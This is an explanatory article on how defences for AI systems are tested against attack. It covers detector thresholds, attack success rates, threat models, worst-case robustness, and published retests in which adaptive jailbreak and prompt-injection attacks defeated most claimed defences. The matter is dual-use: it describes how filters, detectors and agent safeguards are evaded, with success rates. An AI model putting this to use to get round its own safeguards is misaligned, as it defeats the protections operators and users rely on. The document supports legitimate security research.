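# Worst-case testing of AI defences: detection iterations, thresholds and fair adversarial protocols

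## What is measured when a defence is tested?

An attack on an AI system is an input chosen to make the system do something its developer or user wanted to prevent. A *defence* is any measure meant to stop attacks, such as a filter in front of the model, training that teaches the model to refuse, or a step that rewrites the input before the model reads it. Researchers test a defence by attacking it and measuring the percentage of attacks that succeed. That percentage depends as much on the defence's settings and how hard the tester tried as on the defence itself. The same defence on the same model can let through about 10% of attacks in one test and 45% in another, even when both tests are done correctly.

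Most tests of defences for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, concern one of two problems. In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and wants output that the developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, someone else plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them when it reads that text for an innocent user. Both attacks exploit the same weakness. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) explains that the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved document as one sequence of text, with no separate channel to mark which parts are instructions and which are material to work on. The paper calls the two problems "direct" and "indirect" prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr,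 Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" only for the planted kind, which is less confusing.

### Where the methods come from

The testing methods are older than chatbots. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them through 2004 work on spam filters and on to 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to generate *adversarial examples* against neural networks. An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning system err. The classic case is a photograph altered so slightly that a person still sees the same object but the classifier mislabels it.

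*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is the guide to testing for that older setting. The attacker starts from a natural image x and may submit any altered image x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures how far apart two images are and ε is a small limit. The attacker wins if the classifier mislabels x′. An algorithm usually searches for x′ by repeatedly calculating which way to nudge each pixel and then nudging it.

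Language models are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but testing their defences is less clear-cut than it was for image classifiers. Text is made of discrete units, so an attacker can't change it by an arbitrarily small amount, and a forbidden request need not resemble any harmless original. Deciding whether an attack has worked now takes judgement, whereas for image classifiers a wrong label was enough. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still found the methods developed for images unreliable on text, and recommended attacks that search over wordings directly, along with human attackers. Researchers also still use terms from the work on images, including "iterations", which is now used for too many different things.

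### One input through a detector

Many defences are, or contain, a *detector*, which gives each input or output a suspicion score. For the detectors studied in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), this score is the estimated probability that the input is an attack. The surrounding software compares the score with a *threshold*. For example, if a detector checking a user's email for an AI assistant scores a message at 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, it flags the message at a threshold of 0.5 but lets it pass at 0.8.

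The software must also act on the verdict. It may block the message, warn the user or, as Nasr and colleagues describe, replace the model's output with a stock refusal. If the message passes, the model reads it but may still ignore any instruction it contains.

(The scale can also run the other way. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *EvoDefense*, score responses from 1, full compliance with a harmful request, to 10, none at all, so in their system a low score triggers further defence.)

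Now suppose a tester runs 1,000 harmless emails and 200 emails with planted instructions through the assistant's detector. These counts are invented.

| Threshold | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Attacks, flagged | Attacks, passed | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 950 | 180 | 20 | 5% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 990 | 140 | 60 | 1% | 70% |

The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, and the *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of attacks that it flags. The pair of rates in each row is an *operating point*. A TPR is almost meaningless without its FPR, because a detector that flags everything has a TPR of 100%.

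Published tests follow the same pattern. One of the test sets in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) contains 585 harmless and 432 injected tool outputs, which are the texts an agent receives from the software it operates. The paper reports the FPR and TPR at each detector's default threshold of 0.5, and the TPR at the threshold where the FPR is 1%. A low FPR matters because most traffic is harmless and, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out, false alarms interrupt legitimate work and reduce trust in the safeguard.

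Results also depend on what counts as one input. An agent might read ten tool outputs during a task. If the FPR is 1% per output and errors are independent, nearly 10% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.99¹⁰) will trigger at least one false alarm. *Passing the Test You Trained On* therefore also reports a per-task rate for one of its sets. For attacks, *Confidently Wrong* scores planted instructions inside their host documents, because detecting a bare instruction is a different problem from the one a detector faces in use.

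### From flags to attack success

FPR and TPR describe the detector, while the *attack success rate* (ASR) usually describes the whole defended system. ASR is the share of attack goals that the attacker reached within the *attack budget*, which is the test's limit on the attacker's searching, submissions, computing or time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reasonably object that the name is misleading, because the rate counts goals rather than attacks. For example, a tester might try 50 phrasings of each of 100 forbidden requests. If 40 of the requests each have exactly one phrasing that works and the other 60 have none, the ASR is 40%, although only 40 of the 5,000 attacks succeeded.

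ASR also differs from the detector's miss rate. At the 0.5 threshold in the table, 20 of 200 attacks got past the detector, a miss rate of 10%. If the model ignored the planted instruction in 12 of those, the attacker succeeded in only 8, and the ASR is 4%. Papers differ on what counts as a success. In one experiment in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), an attack succeeds once the guardrail allows a query through. Bayoumi and colleagues count a success only when the model's response is itself an instance of the forbidden behaviour.

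Somebody or something has to make that call, and usually it is another model, known as the judge. The judge has error rates of its own. If α is the true share of successes, the ASR that a single-try test will report on average is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where both rates are now the judge's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, each of which attackers truly beat half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The reported ASRs come out at 46% and 60%. The judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems, and that accounts for the whole gap.

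An ASR should also be reported with the rate without the defence and the defence's effect on harmless users. When Bayoumi and colleagues ran a fixed set of attack prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 34.0% succeeded with no defence and 9.7% with their layered defence, which hardens the prompt and then checks the response. The undefended model refused 9.6% of harmless prompts written to look alarming, and the defence raised that to 19.6%.

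### Three quantities called "iterations"

A *detection iteration* is one pass of the detector, or one round of a repeated check, before the defence gives its verdict on an input. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), for example, a small language model judged each prompt 25 times because its answers varied from one run to the next. Each "harmful" answer counted +2 and each "safe" answer −1, and a positive total blocked the prompt. This is a *combination rule*, which turns several answers into one verdict. With 25 valid answers, nine "harmful" ones are enough to block. The defence stopped 99.8% of 1,000 prompts that had succeeded against an undefended model, and wrongly blocked one of 250 normal prompts.

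An *attack step* is one round of the attacker's search for a working input. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked a model behind a filter that screens for improbable text. Their attack success rate (ASR) was 88.0% with 100 steps per request and up to 512 candidate inputs examined at each step. It was 99.3% with up to 500 steps.

An *attempt* is one submission of an attack to the defended system. Using one fixed prompt per goal, Bayoumi and colleagues got past the layered defence on 9.7% of goals. The same defence failed on 45.0% of goals when an attacker could make up to ten attempts, rewriting the prompt after each failure. Some papers report both single-attempt and multi-attempt rates. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injection detection in web browsing, counts a case towards the ASR if any attempt succeeds, and reports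 a separate "seed ASR" for the first attempt alone.

A toy calculation shows why these need separate names. Suppose the detector's answers are random and independent across checks, any single flag blocks the attack, and every attack that passes all the checks reaches its goal. A search of 100 steps finds an input with a 30% chance of passing each check, and a search of 500 steps finds one with a 60% chance.

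| Detection iterations | Attack steps | Attempts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 500 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 97% |
| 2 | 500 | 10 | 99% |

A second check lowers the ASR from 30% to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), since the attack must pass both, but it also gives harmless inputs a second chance of being flagged by mistake. More search steps raise the ASR by improving the input, until the search finds the best input it can. More attempts raise it by submitting the same input again. Ten attempts that each have a 30% chance of success will all fail only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If the detector always returns the same score for the same text, repeating an input doesn't help, and the attacker would have to vary the attempts.

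The three are easy to confuse in print. Li and colleagues use "iterations" for both sides. In one of their tables, it means the number of rounds in which the defence rewrites its protective prompt and checks the response again. For one class of attack on a Qwen model, the attack success rate falls from 8.1% with one round to 2.8% with two, and is 3.4% with ten. In another table, it means the number of rounds the attacker uses, capped at 20, and a higher average favours the defender. Armstrong and colleagues use N for the number of repeated checks in their defence against an attack called Best-of-N, in which N is the number of samples the attacker draws.

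Such mixing can invalidate a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with reported ASRs of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher ASR had drawn 392 responses per goal and needed only one to succeed, while the other had searched for 500 steps and then received a single response per goal. The two ASRs therefore don't show that the first method is nearly three times as good.

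### What the attacker knows

A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, arguing that without one no experiment could count against the claim of robustness. Formal guarantees need one too. A *certificate* is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit succeeds, but it does not cover attacks outside that limit. For instance, the certified guarantee in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* does not extend to an attacker who can send repeated queries.

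Attackers usually have one of three levels of access. With full knowledge ("white-box" access), the attacker has the model's parameters and can watch its internal workings. With scores only, the attacker submits inputs and receives numbers, such as the detector's confidence. With output only, the attacker sees just the final text or verdict. Names for the middle level vary. Nasr and colleagues class it as a form of black-box access, whereas *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, calls it "gray-box". NIST uses "gray-box" for other kinds of partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters.

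The number of steps can differ from the number of attempts, depending on the attacker's access to the system. An attacker with a full copy can search for 500 steps in private and submit once. An attacker who sees only outputs has to search by submitting, so every step is also an attempt, as in the ten-try test by Bayoumi and colleagues.

Attacks also differ in whether they take account of the defence. A *static attack* is fixed before the attacker sees the defence, while an *adaptive attack* is designed or tuned against that particular defence. High access does not make an attack adaptive. Some of the attacks that Li and colleagues used need the target model's parameters, but in their main comparison they prepared every attack against the undefended model and then replayed it with the defence switched on. Those attacks were therefore static, as were the ones behind the fall from 8.1% to 2.8%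 and the 1,000 jailbreaks that Armstrong and colleagues blocked.

A defence has to hold against the strongest attack its threat model allows, which is called *worst-case robustness*. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues already considered tests with non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use in 2019. Such tests can still expose a bad defence with little effort. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), for example, examines detectors at false positive rates of 5% and 1% against an attacker who submits published jailbreak prompts and doesn't try to evade the detector. A detector that misses many of those prompts already has a problem. Catching them all would not show how well it performs against an attacker who knows it is there, which the paper explicitly puts outside its scope.

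## Why is a defence judged by its worst case?

A developer has to choose a defence before releasing it. Attackers act afterwards, so they can pick whichever attack works best against it. To predict how well the defence will work, testers therefore have to look for that attack too.

An invented example shows how much the order matters. A developer can install one of two filters, and an attacker can use one of two kinds of attack. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each pairing.

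| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 5% | 70% |
| Filter 2 | 60% | 10% |

If the attacker had to commit first, the developer would use filter 1 against attack A and filter 2 against attack B, and the attack success rate (ASR) would be at most 10%. In practice the developer commits first, and attackers use attack B against filter 1 and attack A against filter 2. The developer's best choice is then filter 2, with an ASR of 60%. The difference comes only from the order of moves.

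Tests with static attacks give the developer the last move, whereas in real use the attacker has it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The developer can collect samples from that distribution and train on them.

Attackers move last against every version of a defence, even in repeated contests such as spam filtering, where defenders update the filter as new spam arrives. An update comes too late if one successful attack is enough to steal a file.

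### A minimum over attacks

Let A be the set of attacks that the threat model allows. Let h(d, a, g) be 1 if defence d holds when the attacker uses attack a in pursuit of goal g, and 0 if the attacker reaches the goal. The worst-case robustness of d is

R(d) = average over goals g of [ minimum over a in A of h(d, a, g) ],

and the strongest attacker's ASR is 1 − R(d). Carlini and colleagues give a formula of the same shape for image classifiers, with the classifier's largest error in place of the minimum.

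The minimum is taken for each goal before averaging because an attacker can use a different attack for each goal. Suppose one attack succeeds on 40 of 100 goals and another succeeds on 35, including 15 on which the first also succeeds. The better attack alone has an attack success rate (ASR) of 40%, but an attacker who has both can succeed on 60 goals.

Even R(d) is partly an average, as Gilmer and colleagues noted of the equivalent measure for images. A defence with R(d) = 95% may fail every time on the goal an attacker cares about most.

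Averaging over attacks as well would make the result depend on which attacks the tester includes. Filter 1 has an average ASR of 37.5% over attacks A and B. If the tester adds eight close variants of attack A, each succeeding 5% of the time, the average drops to 11.5%. The filter hasn't changed, and attackers who choose attack B still succeed 70% of the time.

Random testing has a similar weakness. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing any failure, so the system would almost certainly look perfect. An attacker who searches for the failure deliberately may find it much sooner.

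### Kerckhoffs's principle

The set A should include attacks by people who know how the defence works. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs laid down this rule for military ciphers in 1883, writing that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can change a key quickly, but it can't easily replace a design that has leaked.

Carlini and colleagues apply *Kerckhoffs's principle* to machine learning and set two conditions for anything the defender keeps secret. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. A defence can meet both conditions by drawing new random numbers for each input, as long as the attacker is assumed to know their distribution. A single random quantity added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can work it out by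 comparing the expected output with the real one.

Keeping a defence's design secret can also protect it less than a defender hopes. MELON, a defence for software agents, runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy request in place of the user's. If both runs take the same action, MELON flags the action as the result of planted instructions. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with an automated search, which reached an ASR of 76% with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge of its design.

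### What a failed attack shows

No tester can try every attack in A. The minimum over the attacks tried can't be lower than the minimum over all of A, so measured robustness is an upper bound on R(d). Likewise, the measured ASR is a lower bound on the strongest attacker's ASR. If a test finds an ASR of 3%, the strongest attacker's ASR could be 3% or 90%.

Gilmer and colleagues complained that attacks give only an upper bound on a defence's strength, while users want a lower bound. Only a certificate gives a lower bound, and that bound holds only within the certificate's stated limit.

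The defender therefore has the heavier burden of proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no such attack exists. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, found the same asymmetry throughout computer security, where observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation should try as hard as possible to break the defence, and can report at most that it did not succeed.

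The formula gives one way to detect a failed attack. Giving the attacker more options enlarges A, which can't raise the minimum over A. If a paper reports that a defence holds up better against an attacker with full access than against one who sees only outputs, the full-access attack isn't working properly. Gilmer and colleagues called this "hardness inversion" and found several published examples.

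### Three meanings of "worst case"

So far only the attack has varied, but "worst case" can also refer to the defence's settings. Suppose a chatbot's owner puts a detector in front of it and can tolerate a false-positive rate (FPR) of up to 2%.

| Threshold | FPR | ASR, static attacks | ASR, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 1% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.2% | 15% | 85% |

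Researchers who propose a defence should choose a threshold, state it, and report the ASR of the strongest attack they can devise at that threshold. Here that is an ASR of 40% at a threshold of 0.5. A paper that reported 4% would have used the right threshold, but its attacks would have been too weak. A paper that reported 1% would also have moved to a threshold at which the chatbot turns away about one harmless message in eight. If it reported that 1% beside the 2% FPR from the middle row, it would describe a detector that doesn't exist, because the two figures come from different thresholds.

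**The strictest usable setting** is what the authors of an attack owe before they call a defence broken. If f is the highest FPR that the owner can accept, the relevant quantity is

V(d) = maximum over settings s with FPR(s) ≤ f of R(d with setting s).

In the example, f is 2% and V(d) is 60%. An attack paper that reported only the 85% ASR would be correct for the threshold of 0.8 but wrong about the detector overall, because the owner could cut the ASR to 40% by changing the threshold. The attacker must also repeat the search at each threshold, because an attack tuned at 0.8 and replayed at 0.5 is a static attack against the stricter detector.

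The number of detection iterations is also a setting. The defence by Armstrong and colleagues runs its check 25 times, so an attack that gets past the check once has not beaten the defence.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested a filter that rejects text containing improbable pairs of neighbouring words or word fragments. They set the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes, a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%. The best attack, adapted to the filter, succeeded on 63% of 300 harmful requests to Llama2-7b, a small model from 2023, compared with 82% without the filter. At an FPR of 5%, the same method struggled to exceed 25% on a subset of 50 requests.

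Whether that attack "breaks" the filter on this model depends on whether anyone could run the filter at 5%, which Boreiko and colleagues doubt. Even the lenient threshold suits some users badly. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 harmful requests, the filter rejected 0.3% of the English versions, 26.3% of the Spanish and 68.7% of the Finnish. The filter measures only how improbable the text is, so it would probably reject a lot of harmless Finnish too, and a threshold that an English-language service could use might be useless in Finland.

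A defence's resistance to attack counts only at settings where the chatbot remains usable. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, compared several jailbreak defences, using a judge model to score each response from 0 (no answer) to 10 (a full answer). Llama Guard, a classifier that screens prompts and responses, looked safest by far, cutting the mean score on attacks from 6.65 to 1.30. But it also cut the mean score on harmless questions from 8.62 to 1.10, so the chatbot barely answered those either. Reš and colleagues warn that this result may reflect the threshold or their implementation, and they don't generalise it to other uses of Llama Guard.

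The weakest setting that a customer might deploy matters to anyone who relies on the product. If a vendor ships the hypothetical detector with an adjustable threshold, some customers will raise it to 0.8 to stop complaints about false alarms. Their exposure is then 85%, whatever the vendor's brochure reports for 0.5. A researcher who publishes the 85% as a warning about that configuration helps those customers. The figure is misleading only if the researcher presents it as the best the detector can do.

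Attack authors must also stay inside the threat model that the defence claims. When Athalye and colleagues retested image defences in 2018, they kept to each paper's limit on how far an attacker could alter an image. Carlini and colleagues don't count an attack outside the limit as a break of the defence, but they regard it as useful research because it shows where the defence stops working.

### Do real attackers try this hard?

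Many critics think that worst-case tests imagine the wrong attackers. Researchers had designed subtle alterations to stop signs that could make a self-driving car misread them. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over instead, which takes no expertise and works every time. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, and in 2018 they could not find a convincing one.

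*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. (A gradient is the calculation that shows an attacker which way to nudge an input.) A security company also gave the researchers about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its detector could not classify with confidence. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been around for decades.

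They also described Facebook's spam filter, which had four layers. The first layers blocked attacks that relied on mass querying, and spammers got no instant verdict to learn from. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, likewise observes that researchers often study a model alone, though in practice it is part of a larger system.

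*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers on network intrusion detectors can't see the model's gradients, and that the detectors aren't designed for outsiders to query. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in that field.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the phishing sample contained only pages that had left the detector uncertain. A page that fooled the detector completely would have been confidently classified as harmless and never entered the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the claim in their title.

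Attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) supposes that an attacker without them would run a similar search, trying random changes and keeping the best. Limited access slows the search but doesn't necessarily make it fail.

The stop sign example is an argument against choosing A too narrowly. Adding "knock the sign over" to the permitted attacks can only lower R(d), so accepting Gilmer and colleagues' point makes the worst case worse. With language models, the simplest attack is usually a person trying different wordings, and Nasr and colleagues included it. More than 500 people took part in their competition, often with limited information about the system. On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Few real attackers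 can call on 500 people, although the participants did not need gradients.

Facebook's layered defence is a good reason to test the whole system and include its query limits in the threat model. The tester should still use the strongest attack those limits allow.

### Attacks cost money

Apruzzese and colleagues also argue on economic grounds that any attack will succeed given enough resources, so the purpose of a defence is to make attacks more expensive. Real attackers take the cheapest route to what they want. Research papers rarely measure this cost. Of 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour.

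The number of queries an attack uses is a poor measure of the effort it takes. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. An attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's method.

Nasr and colleagues reply that the computation needed for an attack protects a system only if the amount is enormous. Breaking a good cipher, for example, would take more computation than anyone can perform. They don't count a defence as secure in that sense if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in 24 hours.

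Boreiko and colleagues show that a defence can seem more robust merely because attacking it takes more computation. They compared their word-pair filter with one that uses the language model itself to judge how improbable a text is. The best adapted attack succeeded on 62% of 50 requests against either filter, but the median attack took about 5.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations against the word-pair filter and 2.3 × 10¹⁷ against the model-based one. A tester with limited computation could have stopped early and reported that the model-based filter was safer. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for a data-centre GPU, the median attacks would take about 9 and 39 minutes respectively.

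Thirty extra minutes might deter a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message, but it won't deter someone stealing a company's customer records. The economic argument is right that an attacker's effort matters. Reporting the ASR together with the attack budget lets readers compare that effort with what their own attackers stand to gain. They can't make that comparison when a low ASR comes from a low-budget attack and the budget isn't reported.

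### Average harm

Another objection is that worst-case methods sacrifice too much for rare events. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argued that training image classifiers against the worst possible alteration can be overly conservative and hurt ordinary performance. They proposed robustness to most alterations instead of all. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the case and compares it with control engineering, where designers often require a system to work with high probability.

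Whether a defence withstands "most" alterations depends on the distribution they are drawn from. Camera noise and bad weather follow such a distribution, so the proposal makes sense for accidents, but attackers look for the exceptions. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), which itself aims to improve probabilistic robustness, reports earlier work in which random alterations during training improved that kind of robustness but left worst-case robustness near zero.

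In the end, the operator of a service still cares most about average harm. Suppose 1,000 attacks arrive in a month. Of these, 990 are copies of published jailbreaks, which succeed 2% of the time, and 10 are tailored to the defence and succeed 90% of the time. About 20 of the copies and 9 of the tailored attacks succeed, for an overall rate of 2.9%. If every success does equal damage, the operator should worry more about the copies.

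But the 2.9% depends as much on that month's attackers as on the defence. If tailored attacks rise to 100 out of 1,000, the overall rate increases to 10.8% with the defence unchanged. An operator can estimate harm by combining the two ASRs with a forecast of who will attack. Without the worst-case figure, the operator can't work out how a different mix of attackers would affect the overall rate.

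Herley argues that if security means nothing bad will ever happen, no evidence can show that a precaution is unnecessary. New attacks add precautions to the list, but nothing removes them, and nobody can rank them. Herley's example is a six-character lowercase password that had protected an account at a major online retailer for fifteen years. That record doesn't refute the advice to use a longer password, because a break-in might still happen.

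This is a fair criticism of anyone who demands protection against every imaginable attack. It applies less to a worst-case test with a stated threat model and budget. One experiment can refute the claim that "no attack within 500 steps succeeds on more than 10% of these goals", and Herley accepts that predictions with a time limit are testable in this way. Testers can also rank two defences that face the same goals, permitted attacks and budget, as long as they adapt the attack to each defence.

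### Defences with modest claims

Some defences are not meant to stop a determined attacker. Gilmer and colleagues noted in 2018 that companies often deployed malware classifiers assuming a motivated attacker could fool them, because the classifiers still caught known malware from unsophisticated criminals. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can usefully block some opportunistic attacks.

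AlcaTRAz, a recent example, inserts punctuation into each prompt to disrupt the wording that jailbreaks rely on. An evolutionary search chooses where the punctuation goes. Reš and colleagues distinguish an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists, one who knows what kind of defence it is, and one who knows the exact insertion rule. They tested only the unaware attacker, using 22 fixed types of attack on 33 models, and they say explicitly that they don't claim robustness against an attacker who knows the rule.

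Carlini and colleagues, who see little use in tests with static attacks, would call this result a bare minimum. That seems too harsh, because Reš and colleagues state their paper's limits plainly. If a researcher tuned an attack to AlcaTRAz's rule and succeeded, that would not refute anything they claimed. The successful attack would still matter to anyone thinking of installing AlcaTRAz, because attackers can read the paper too.

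To keep the rule secret like a cipher key, an operator would need it to be easy to replace and hard for an attacker to infer. Replacing it would take a lot of computation. The published search took 105 generations, each with 50 candidate rules and 230 training prompts, or about 1.2 million calls to the target model and as many to the judge. Reš and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could infer the rule by querying the system, and nobody has shown that it would be hard to infer.

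Modest claims about a defence also need to be tested under the conditions they cover. Against ready-made attacks by people who knew nothing about it, AlcaTRAz reduced the share of responses that largely or fully complied (scores of 8 to 10) from 49.8% to 26.9%, while the mean score on harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. That is a real improvement, but more than a quarter of the responses to these attacks still largely or fully complied.

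## How much claimed robustness has survived retesting?

Very little claimed robustness has survived retesting. Four large retests between 2017 and 2025 covered 44 defences whose designers had reported encouraging results, and the retesters beat 42 of them at least partly.

That isn't a failure rate for defences in general, because retesters choose what to attack. The 2018 team left out defences with a mathematical proof, and the 2025 team left out designs its attacks could rarely work on. But the choice of targets explains only some of the failures. In 2017 the retesters took the first seven papers on their subject, and in 2018 they took every paper at one conference that made a certain kind of claim. Those two retests covered 19 defences, and 17 failed.

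### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

The first three retests are old and cover image classifiers, but researchers repeated many of the same mistakes when they moved on to language models.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten detectors for altered images. They considered three attackers: one who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows its type and how it was trained, and one who has a full copy of it. They rebuilt seven of the detectors because the designers hadn't released their code.

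Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten did much worse than their designers believed, because the retesters used a stronger general-purpose attack. One detector, which reads the classifier's internal layers, caught 99% of images made with two weaker methods. Against the stronger attack, the best version the retesters could train had a true-positive rate (TPR) of 81% and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 28%. Another design chained several detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Its designers had reported a TPR of 80% for the first detector, with no false positives. On the retesters' images of handwritten digits, that detector had a TPR of 62% and an FPR of 37%, and the full chain flagged 92% of the harmless digits.

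Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against an attacker with a full copy, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The detector that resisted best ran the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off, and flagged the image if the answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of the altered images in the first adaptive attack, and would have seemed fairly robust if testing had stopped there. Carlini and Wagner worked out why the attack had failed, changed what it was optimising for, and got past the detector 98% of the time. On colour photographs the alterations had to be about five times larger than usual, but were still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner call this detector the only one of the ten they did not completely break.

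Athalye and colleagues retested all nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access and gave no formal proof. Their attacks ran for between 100 and 10,000 steps. Seven of the defences owed their good results to *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that the calculation an attacker normally follows gave missing or misleading directions. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, and the team found them by approximating the missing directions. They beat six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

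One team had dismissed a stronger attack on its randomised defence as "computationally impossible". The retesters ran an attack that took all of the randomness into account, and the classifier's accuracy, the share of images it still labelled correctly under attack, fell from 32.8% to zero. The table gives this result and some others from the 2018 and 2020 retests.

| Retest | Defence | Accuracy, original test | Accuracy, retest |
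|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Randomly resizing and padding the image | 32.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| 2018 | Coarser pixel encoding, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| 2018 | Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |
| 2020 | Keeping only each layer's strongest signals, plus adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

The two defences that held up in 2018 were both forms of adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attack images. One still labelled 47% of images correctly under attack. The other was the cascade version in the table. Its designers had tested it with a strong attack from the start, so they claimed only modest robustness, and the retest barely reduced it. Two other defences in the table added something to adversarial training and did worse than adversarial training alone.

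A few designers responded to the 2018 retest. One team, which had proposed rebuilding each image from patches of clean ones, replied that the defence might be stronger against an attacker who lacked full details of the process. That may be true, but such an attacker is weaker than the one in the retest.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences with an adaptive test rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They retested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, choosing one for each idea and reporting every one they chose. Eleven of the thirteen papers included an attempt at an adaptive test, but all thirteen defences failed when retested.

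Many designers had reused an attack that beat some earlier defence without working out what would beat theirs. Others had stopped their attacks too soon. For the defence in the last row of the table, the designers ran attacks for 20 to 40 steps, while the retesters ran theirs for 100 and used 20,000 small random changes to the image to estimate which changes would help the attack. Another defence's designers reported that their detector caught 71.4% of attacks. After the retesters changed the attack's objective, the detector caught none, so it flagged harmless images more often than attacks.

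The retesters needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. They contacted every team of designers before publishing. One team didn't respond, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked, so the failures are unlikely to have come from faulty copies of the defences. Tramèr and colleagues add that some of the underlying ideas may still have merit, but nobody could tell from the original tests.

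### Twelve defences for language models

Designers of defences for language models mostly went back to static attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that adaptive testing in this field was in a worse state in 2025 than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. To show what designers were missing, they retested twelve defences, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds protective wording that an algorithm has optimised against jailbreaks.
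- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text for attacks.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while it reads the input, and flags the input if the model fails. MELON, the defence that runs the agent a second time with a dummy request, also belongs here.

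The retesters used four kinds of attack, choosing for each defence the ones they thought most likely to work. They used the first, which followed gradients, only on RPO. In the second, a language model read the method section of the defence's paper, then learned by trial and error in 32 sessions of five tries for each sample. The third was an evolutionary search in which one language model proposed variations and another scored them, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. The fourth was a public competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know whether a defence was running.

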